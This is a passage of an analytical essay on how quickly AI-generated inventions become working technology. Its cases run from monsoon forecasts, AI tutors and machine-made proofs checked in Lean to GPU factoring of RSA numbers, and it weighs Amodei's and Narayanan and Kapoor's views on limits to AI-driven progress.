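*Technology Sophistication Across Establishments* (Comin, Cirera and Cruz, 2025) concludes that more sophisticated technologies are appropriate for rich and poor countries alike, and attributes over half of the gap in farm productivity to differences in technological sophistication. This seems to contradict the idea that a technology can fail outside the place it was designed for, but both could be true. A pump or a cold store may be useful almost anywhere, while a seed has to survive local pests and diseases. A poor country can lose both from using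 simple equipment and from planting seeds bred for somewhere else.

### Ballpoint pens without the steel

China made about 38 billion ballpoint pens a year in the mid-2010s, more than any other country, but imported the steel for the tips. A tip is a small metal ball in a stainless steel socket. According to Caixin Global's *China Steelmaker Finally Puts the Ball in Ballpoint Pen* (2017), the ball is easy to make, but the socket needs an unusually fine, dense steel. Chinese companies bought more than 1,000 tons of this steel a year, mostly from Japan and Switzerland.

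They also lacked the machines. Qiu Zhiming, the head of a large Chinese pen maker, said on television that only Switzerland had a machine precise enough for the best tips, according to Marketplace's *Why can't China make a good ballpoint pen?* (2015). Qiu said that China imported both the ball and the socket. That doesn't quite fit Caixin's account, though a ball can be easy to make and still be cheaper to import.

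Premier Li Keqiang asked publicly why one of the world's largest steelmakers had to import material for pens. In January 2017 the state-owned company Taiyuan Iron & Steel announced that it had managed to make the material after five years of trial and error. It had to find the right mix of alloys and draw the steel into wire 2.3 millimeters thick, according to the South China Morning Post. *The write stuff* (Yang and Sun, 2017) quotes one of the company's engineers, who said the wire needs "an exact proportion of microelements". Those proportions are hard to work out from a finished pen.

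The small size of the market may help explain the delay, which people often described as a failure of Chinese engineering. The imported steel cost about $17.3 million a year, according to Fortune (2017), or about a twentieth of a cent per pen. Few large steelmakers would spend five years on a market of that size without some prompting from the government. The five years show that the steel was difficult to make, but China might still have made it a decade earlier if anyone had thought it worth the money.

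Pen makers managed in the meantime by buying what they lacked. A country can use a technology without being able to make every part of it, as long as its suppliers keep selling.

### Monsoon forecasts by text message

An AI system also has assumptions about local conditions built into it, some of them through its training data. A model trained mainly on American and European sources about farming would have a lot of information about pests targeted by dozens of patents and little about those targeted by one or two. It might give a farmer in Kenya advice better suited to Iowa. Acemoglu (2022) argues, without measuring the effect, that AI is likely to make the misfit worse, because firms can now aim new technology more precisely at what they want, and firms in rich countries mostly want to save labor.

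AI could make adaptation much cheaper, which would help most where the market is small. If adapting a product to a region costs $5 million and farmers there would pay only $2 million for it, nobody will do it, but somebody might if AI cuts the cost to $1 million. For a seed, though, AI can cut only part of the cost, because breeders still have to grow the plants for several seasons to see whether they survive.

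Weather forecasting is a favorable case because the models learn from records that cover the whole globe, including India. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry and the University of Chicago sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers by text message. The Chicago team had first tested several AI models on the Indian monsoon. The best forecasts came from combining Google's NeuralGCM, the European weather center's AI system, and historical data.

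Farmers who sow after a first shower can lose their seedlings if the rain then stops, so they want to know when the continuous rains will start. The blend predicted the arrival of the rains up to a month ahead. It also predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's progress north, according to Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone and worked on the messages.

The best response to a forecast depends on the farm. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, note that a forecaster who doesn't know each farmer's circumstances can't prescribe the best action. If the forecast gives probabilities, farmers can weigh them against their own circumstances. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the rains will last, and that sowing now earns an extra $20 if they do. A farmer who would lose $60 if the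 rains stopped should wait, because the expected result of sowing is a loss of $4 (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60). A neighbor with cheaper seed, who would lose only $20, should sow, because the expected gain is $8. Giving both farmers the same advice would be wrong for one of them.

The evidence that the forecasts are accurate is stronger than the evidence that they help farmers. The economist Michael Kremer said they were likely to generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spent, but he made this estimate before any harvest had been measured. An earlier experiment in the state of Telangana gives it some support. Farmers who got a forecast a month ahead changed what they spent on planting and made substantial savings, according to the University of Chicago. But that experiment tested the value of having a forecast, not the accuracy of these AI models. One well-predicted monsoon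 is also a short record for a forecast that so many people may come to rely on.

### Two AI tutors, two places

Two randomized trials of AI tutors found very different gains in mathematics. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a gain of 0.06–0.08 standard deviations over a school year in Tennessee, which would move the same student to about the 53rd percentile.

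| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini | Khan Academy exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo |
| Students | Ordinary math classes in 12 schools | Students below grade level in 18 schools |
| How they used it | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it | During individual practice, if they chose to ask |
| Time | About 15 hours over eight weeks | About 30 minutes of practice a week over two school years |
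| Comparison group | Usual math lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other math software |

AI tutors may do more good where qualified teachers are scarce, but these trials can't show that, because almost everything else about them differed too.

The Tennessee students hardly used the tutor. On two out of three practice days, the median student sent it no messages at all. Even when an exercise session included a mistake, that student wrote to the tutor only 17% of the time. Their gains were about what other research predicts for Khan Academy without AI, so the trial is weak evidence of how much Khanmigo helps a student who talks to it. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the lesson around conversation with the tutor, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for.

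The students also differed. In Sierra Leone, students gained 0.195 more for each standard deviation higher they started. At that rate, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06, much the same as in Tennessee, where everyone in the program had started below grade level. This calculation is rough and the match may be a coincidence, but the choice of students alone could produce a difference of this size.

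Chance could also explain some of the difference between the two results. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee result. A standard deviation also may not represent the same amount of mathematics in both places, because it depends on the test and on how much the students vary.

The Sierra Leone trial also gave each school a full-time monitor, who charged the devices before lessons and dealt with technical problems. A school without that help might get less out of the same tablets. Adapting the tutor's content was much easier than providing a monitor. Teachers learned to add a sentence to their prompts giving the students' grade and the Sierra Leone setting.

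Isolating the effect of place would require the same tool, lesson plan and test in many places, with a randomly chosen comparison group in each. Google is running trials of Guided Learning in several countries, which should come closer to this. Researchers can also hold the place fixed and vary the support. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal did this in 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, as reported in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. All of the schools already had Khan Academy, and the experiment tested whether more help with organizing its use would raise learning. The gains in the title came from this extra help.

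## Software, mathematics and robots: where AI does the building

In most cases so far, AI supplied a design, a prediction or an explanation, and people had to build, test and organize everything else. But a proof or a program consists of symbols, so an AI system can produce the finished thing as well as the idea for it. The implementation gap should therefore be short wherever a computer can both check a result and put it to use. Both conditions matter, because a computer can check a proof about a machine that nobody has built, and it can run a program whose mistakes nobody has found.

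### 722 papers in a day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

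The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with a proof that a computer could check. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The other papers, almost 400 of them, depend on human readers. Hardly anyone can have read them all in a day, so three early withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain.

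### What a proof checker checks

In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a mathematical statement as code and then writes a proof of it. Lean checks every step, so it would catch a wrong sign even in an otherwise convincing argument.

The formal statement of a theorem is easy to get wrong. Xena gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. This kind of mistake does little harm, because Lean will reject every attempt to prove the false statement.

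A statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper is more likely to go unnoticed, because Lean will accept its proof. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code covers only an intermediate result. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, and Xena's author has no reason to expect problems with the rest.

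Reading the statement usually takes much less work than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, and about 5,600 of those contain definitions that a reader has to trust.

Once people have confirmed the statement, nobody has to build anything, because the proof that Lean accepted shows that the statement is true. Checking the largest proofs takes a large computer, though. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Xena's author did not have enough computer memory to check it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

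### Uses for a finished proof

A correct proof may have no use outside mathematics. One of OpenAI's papers gives a new limit on how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented and its practical value "none". The result lets some algorithms replace random choices with fixed ones, but the random versions were already fast.

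Even a proof about computing may not give anyone a better program. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, includes a method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the method taught in school. When n is 10,000, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion. But the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, and if it is above 1,000, the new method is slower even at that size. Nobody uses earlier methods with low exponents because their multipliers are so large, and the exponent alone doesn't show whether the new method has the same problem.

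Mathematicians can use a proof right away, but to get much from it they have to understand it. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its release of 722 papers "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). If a specialist needed two weeks for each paper, reading them all would take one person about 30 working years, or a few hundred specialists several weeks each. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven experts on proof checkers, including Avigad and Buzzard, support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they worry about calls to do it as fast as possible and think a rushed job would probably do lasting damage.

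AI systems can build on a result before people have read it. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the result about primes, so the model was already building on its own work. This saves time but also spreads mistakes, and in one case a single wrong sign invalidated three papers. Proof checking matters more when results appear faster than people can read them.

### An old algorithm on new chips

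In September 2026, AI agents did the engineering for an idea people already had. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, each user publishes a large number and keeps secret the two primes that multiply to give it. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. Finding them is very hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication.

The best known method for large numbers, the general number field sieve, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. A simpler version of the idea factors 1,649:

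- 41² = 1,681, which is 32 more than 1,649.
- 43² = 1,849, which is 200 more.
- Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
- 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves 114 when divided by 1,649. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
- 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The sieving stage collects facts like the first two, and a second stage finds a combination of them that makes a square. For a number with hundreds of digits, both stages require an enormous amount of computation.

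| Number | Length | Factored | Computing time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | About 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | About 13 GPU-years | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | About 30 GPU-years | 10 days |

(A GPU does the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, so a GPU-year is far more work than a core-year.)

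All three computations used versions of CADO-NFS, an open-source program with about 275,000 lines of code. Its developers started work in 2007, according to Thome's *Large-scale computations for PKC* (2024). For RSA-260, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition moved the heavy parts of CADO-NFS to GPUs. The company's Devin agents helped write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organize the runs, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct facts, and the whole job used about $414,000 worth of computing. Lu estimates that his sieving was about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known method.

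Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again 16 days later by factoring RSA-896 with Claude (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Claude adapted CADO-NFS and ran it as low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs when Anthropic's regular work left them free (technews, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, 2026). The job used 30 GPU-years of computation in 10 days, an average of about 1,100 GPUs at a time.

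The idea of using GPUs dated back to at least April 2020, when a reader commenting on *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, remarked that CADO-NFS looked suitable for them. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the program's main authors, expected RSA-260 to take only about three times as much computing as RSA-250, according to Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. The record therefore stood for six years for lack of someone willing to do the programming and pay for the computing.

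The agents probably greatly reduced the programming effort, but nobody has measured how long a good team would have needed without them. Anthropic also happened to have thousands of spare GPUs, which few of the people who could have used the idea in 2020 had.

### A finished proof for an unfinished computer

Better engineering won't make it feasible to factor the RSA numbers in ordinary use, which have 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring website, estimates that factoring one would take 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. Another tenfold improvement would still leave 100 billion GPU-years. Factoring an old 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs.

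In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that a large quantum computer could use to factor a 2,048-bit number. More than thirty years later, nobody has built a large enough machine, and the largest number anybody has factored with the algorithm on real hardware is 21, by the same website's count.

Encryption experts have prepared for that machine by designing systems based on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking these systems involves finding unusually short distances between points. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that solves certain lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. This means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. If n is 256, 2ⁿ is about 10⁷⁷, while a typical quasi-polynomial formula,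 n raised to the power log₂ n, gives about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The paper concerns kinds of encryption other than RSA, despite rumors that it had broken RSA (Ferreira, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026). Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, said the result won't threaten today's encryption (Constantin, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm doesn't break the main US lattice standards, though the group expects the attack to improve.

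Lean has checked the proofs, so the mathematics is finished. But the algorithm is not yet a working technology, because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it.

It may still affect what people do now. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages and wait for a machine that can decrypt them, and replacing an encryption system takes years. US standards, for example, discourage RSA after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Cryptographers therefore want to hear about a weakness long before anybody can exploit it.

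### Flaws pile up faster than fixes

Software fixes can lag behind the discovery of flaws, even though computers can both run and test software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of security flaws that AI had found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws with a recorded fix and another 4,866 that the software's maintainers had been told about, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

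Finding a software flaw is easier to automate than repairing it. A tester needs only one input that makes the program fail, and a computer can confirm the failure by running the program on that input. A repair has to prevent that failure without breaking anything users depend on. No single run can confirm that, and a program's tests rarely cover every use.

A thousand copies of an AI system can search for software flaws at once, but all their reports about one program may go to the same two maintainers, who may be volunteers. The maintainers have to reproduce each flaw, decide how serious it is and review the proposed fix. AI can write the fix, but the maintainers are responsible if it goes wrong. After they release a new version, users still have to install it.

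The total work may not be very large. If each repair took one working day, 100 engineers could fix the 4,866 flaws in about ten weeks. But outside engineers don't know why the code looks the way it does, and they usually can't change the official version without the maintainers' approval. Paying maintainers to spend more time on repairs might help more than finding another thousand flaws.

VulnCheck's count may also make repair look slower than it is. A flaw reported last week counts the same as one that maintainers have ignored for months, and the ledger may not show a fix right away.

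### "AI scientists fail" in 2025

Not long ago, critics said that AI had plenty of ideas but couldn't carry them out even on a computer. In June 2025, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, argued that this was the main thing holding back systems meant to do research by themselves. They collected scores from several tests of computing work:

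| Test | Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | Win a medal in machine-learning contests | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch | o1 | 26% |
| SciReplicate-Bench | Turn a published algorithm into working code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's computed results | GPT-4o | 55.6% |

On PaperBench, o1 got 43.4% of the credit for writing code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1.8% for running code successfully and 0.7% for matching the paper's results. Zhu and colleagues took this drop as a sign that models could write code but couldn't get it to work. But the scores come from two different models, so part of the drop may be due to differences between them.

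They also had a review model grade 28 papers written by five AI systems. The best system averaged 4.63 out of 10, where 6 was acceptable, and the review model found weak experiments in all 28 papers. These grades are weaker evidence than the test scores because an AI model assigned them and two of the five systems had only two or three papers each.

The paper is out of date as a description of AI in late 2026. Claude has since adapted a 275,000-line program to different hardware and used it to break a record, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a far larger piece of working code than any PaperBench task required. Companies chose to publish these successes, so they don't give a success rate to compare with the old scores, but they show that agents can finish long computing jobs when the result is easy to check.

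AI agents do less well at choosing which experiment to run, as the LabBench test showed. Zhu and colleagues also argued that checking ideas is a bigger obstacle than coming up with them. That claim is less outdated than the scores they reported, at least where checking an idea means growing cells or treating patients.

### Robots on a car line and in a simulator

Robots could allow AI to do manual work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a robot-control model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate.

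A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but a production line may need more. At that rate, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift fails about 20 times, and someone has to notice and fix each failure. Longer jobs fail more often, because every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 96% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Raising that to 96% would require a success rate of about 99.6% on each step.

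General-purpose language models can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This result can't be compared directly with that of DeepMind's system, which was tested on different tasks in a factory.

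Neither figure shows how a robot would cope with unfamiliar work. Packing parts on a car line is repetitive, and a factory can control the lighting, the containers and the order in which parts arrive. Robots in automated materials laboratories have the same advantage. A simulator can offer more variety, but it only approximates how a cable bends or a greasy part slips, and it leaves out wear on the robot's hand unless somebody programs it in.

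Building a new invention is less predictable than either test. BASF's engineers had to find out why a steel tube had burst, and the Science Museum's had to work out where thousands of parts were catching. A robot might be able to do some of that, but packing known parts isn't evidence that it can. A better test would put a robot in a workshop it had never seen, give it drawings with a few mistakes, and count how often a person had to step in before the machine worked.

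## Does more intelligence remove the remaining limits?

An AI system far more capable than today's would still need laboratories to test its ideas, materials to build them with and people willing to use the results. Skeptics conclude that machine-generated inventions won't become working technologies much sooner than other inventions do. Their argument has three premises:

1. New technology needs inputs besides intelligence, such as experiments, machines, official permission and customers.
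2. Intelligence cannot fully replace those inputs.
3. AI does not quickly increase the supply of them.

If all this is true, AI can produce inventions only as fast as the other inputs allow, though that may still be very fast. A research group that spends most of its time puzzling over results could speed up many times before it ran short of laboratory space. People can therefore accept every premise and still disagree about whether AI could make progress 1.5 or ten times faster.

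### Ten times the thinking speed

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The same formula works for a research project. If people spend a share p of the project's time thinking, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 12 months, four of thinking and eight of experiments, so p is one third. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the four months shrink to 0.4 and the project takes 8.4 months, which is 1.43 times faster. Even instant thinking would leave eight months of experiments, so the project can be at most 1.5 times faster.

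| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

The Chinese commentary *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (Huxiu, 2026) applies the law to AI research itself. Training a large model takes months no matter how quickly someone designs it, and new data centers take years because of chip deliveries and construction.

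The formula treats the eight months of experiments as fixed, but a better thinker might need fewer experiments. If AI also halved the number of experiments, the project would take 4.4 months and run 2.7 times faster. Halving the experiments saves four months here, slightly more than the 3.6 months saved by making the thinking ten times faster.

The formula also describes a single project. If ten teams worked on ten such projects at once, each project would still take 8.4 months, but ten times as many would be finished in that time. This would require ten laboratories, so it helps only if somebody can supply them.

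### Output that levels off

Economists have a similar formula for a whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical sector, which moves and makes things, and an intelligence sector, which covers any work that people can do remotely. If P is the output of the physical sector and I is the output of the intelligence sector, the economy produces

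Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number τ, between 0 and 1, measures how important the physical sector is, and ρ measures how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. The two outputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below 0.

The table keeps P at 1 and τ at two thirds while intelligence grows.

| Intelligence (I) | Total output if ρ = −1 | Total output if ρ = −0.5 | Total output if ρ = 0.5 |
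|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.68 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 16.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 1,156 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 2.25 | Unlimited |

When ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks toward zero as intelligence grows, so total output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. More intelligence can't raise the ceiling, but doubling the physical output doubles it. (The ρ = −1 column matches the results of Amdahl's law because the two formulas are then identical, with 1 − τ in place of p.)

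The answer depends almost entirely on ρ, which nobody has measured for AI. For their main scenario, Kording and Marinescu borrow an estimate of how easily manufacturers can replace workers with equipment. That is a reasonable starting point, but replacing a laboratory experiment with a calculation is a different kind of substitution and may be easier or harder.

The argument for saturation draws on several kinds of evidence. The strongest is probably the economic record of computing, because it covers whole economies over a long time. Computing power has doubled about every two years for decades, yet information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. But those computers couldn't design an experiment or write a program by themselves, so their record may be a poor guide to what AI agents will do.

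AI can also be compared with very intelligent people, who don't succeed in proportion to their test scores. An American study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQs were too low. This shows the limits of IQ tests, but we can't infer much from it about the effect of adding millions of capable researchers.

The surveys of AI users are out of date. In late 2024, Americans who used generative AI, mostly chatbots, reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or an average of 1.4% across all workers. AI agents have since adapted large programs and written long formal proofs, so the results could be very different today.

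### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts that intelligence has limits but still expects enormous progress. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could happen after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies of it would each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and direct laboratory equipment through a computer.

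He suggests that economists study the *marginal returns to intelligence*, or how much a little more intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. His example is an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that could limit the benefits of intelligence in the same way, and thinks some of them will become less limiting over time.

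| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What more intelligence might do later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate | Find tests in lab dishes that replace tests on animals |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more accelerator data | Help build a larger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Predict only slightly further |
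| Constraints from humans | Trial rules, habits and governments | Improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Chaos is one limit that extra skill does little to overcome. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

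Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

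His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some of the discoveries could also have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general gene-editing tool for another 25 years. Many of the projects were small and cheap, so a shortage of money or equipment doesn't explain the delay. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

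He doesn't expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of attempts, one after another.

The fact that some scientists make several big discoveries is weaker evidence for the importance of talent than it seems. A first big discovery brings a scientist more money, better students and better equipment, which make a second more likely. Talent may explain part of the pattern, but so may these resources, which skeptics say AI lacks.

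CRISPR is better evidence. It fits Brian Potter's finding that many inventions appeared decades after they became feasible, which leaves plenty of delay to remove. The backlog of overlooked discoveries will eventually run out, though. At one major discovery a year, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 50 to 100 of them. Amodei thinks hundreds are waiting, which would be enough for his forecast. But if most of the discoveries that look easy turn out to need a measurement nobody has made yet, progress would slow again after an early burst.

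Even then, somebody has to turn the discoveries into medicines. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since a trial needs many patients to detect a small benefit. This explanation is correct but incomplete. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

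Finding rare harms still takes thousands of patients, even when a treatment has a large benefit. Amodei also thinks regulators should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. For Moderna's vaccine, the wait between doses and the FDA's follow-up period alone came to about three months. His timetable would have meant accepting less evidence, which may have been right in a pandemic but would be hard to justify for a mild condition such as acne.

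### Speed limits on AI itself

Amodei mostly asks how fast AI could produce discoveries, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how fast anyone could put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects on society to take decades.

They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. By "invention" they mean new AI methods and abilities, not the drugs or machines that AI might design. By "innovation" they mean products that use these methods. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion is getting law firms to adopt the tool.

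Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, gives speed limits for each stage:

| Stage | Speed limits |
|---|---|
| Invention (AI methods and abilities) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation (products) | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably, and the last problems take longest |
| Diffusion: early use | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
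| Diffusion: adaptation | Organizations, laws and social norms have to change |

Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows the next round of improvement, because AI systems have already learned most of what they can from the internet and increasingly have to learn from being used. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies had to add cars to the road gradually to avoid endangering people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because its mistakes harmed nobody.

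In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The figure is from 2025 and is a poor guide to use today, but it shows that people can be slow to use a tool they already have.

They also argue that AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't causing the delay. Earlier software has already made many of those parts faster, and the bottleneck is often a regulation or an institution. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

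Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only partly to inventions generated by AI. A patient can take a pill designed by AI without learning to use AI, and a pharmacist can sell it without reorganizing the shop. Amodei similarly observes that doctors and patients usually adopt new medicines once someone has developed them. For such products, the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe matter most inside the laboratories and companies that develop them.

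### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on AI getting more out of each experiment. Suppose one of 1,000 parts in a machine is faulty. An engineer who tests the parts one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. If the engineer can instead test half of the remaining parts together each time and see whether the fault is among them, about ten tests are enough.

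Even a highly intelligent engineer needs at least about ten yes-or-no tests to find one faulty part among 1,000, unless there is already some reason to suspect certain parts. Each test can at best halve the possibilities, and reducing 1,000 to one takes ten halvings. This is a simple case of the minimum number of attempts that Amodei describes. Ordinary research may take far more attempts than the minimum. BASF's chemists ran about 20,000 tests on ammonia catalysts, and a better theory of catalysts would surely have made most of them unnecessary.

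Skeptics can reply that the engineer in this example has an unusually convenient test. A chemist usually can't test 500 candidate catalysts together and learn which half contains the best one. Many experiments also give noisy results, so researchers have to repeat them. AI may still help a lot, but the saving will vary by field, so a single number for all of science would be misleading.

Simulation could replace some experiments. Amodei hopes for cell and animal models, or even computer simulations, that predict much better what a drug will do in people. Simulation would turn physical work into work a computer can do, which in Kording and Marinescu's terms would raise ρ. If ρ rose above 0, the ceiling would disappear.

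A simulation has to get the relevant facts right, and somebody has to check it against reality. Judging by chemists' attempts to make predicted compounds, simulation works best where they already have a lot of data, so it saves fewer experiments on new substances than on familiar ones. AI could gradually expand the range of familiar substances, but it would need experiments to do so.

A related dispute is over how much experience an AI system needs. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. An AI that needed as little practice might not require decades of data from the road. The group sees no reason why AI couldn't learn even faster than people.

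That is a good reply to the claim that learning must be slow, but we still have to prove that the result is safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving car that never had a fatal crash would have to drive about 300 million miles before anyone could be 95% sure that it was safer. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 18 months. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would put more people at risk if the car turned out to be dangerous.

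People let teenagers drive on much less evidence of safety than they require of self-driving cars. A society could choose to trust the cars as readily, but a software fault would affect every car running the program, while a bad driver is a danger mainly on one road.

### Can AI supply what is missing?

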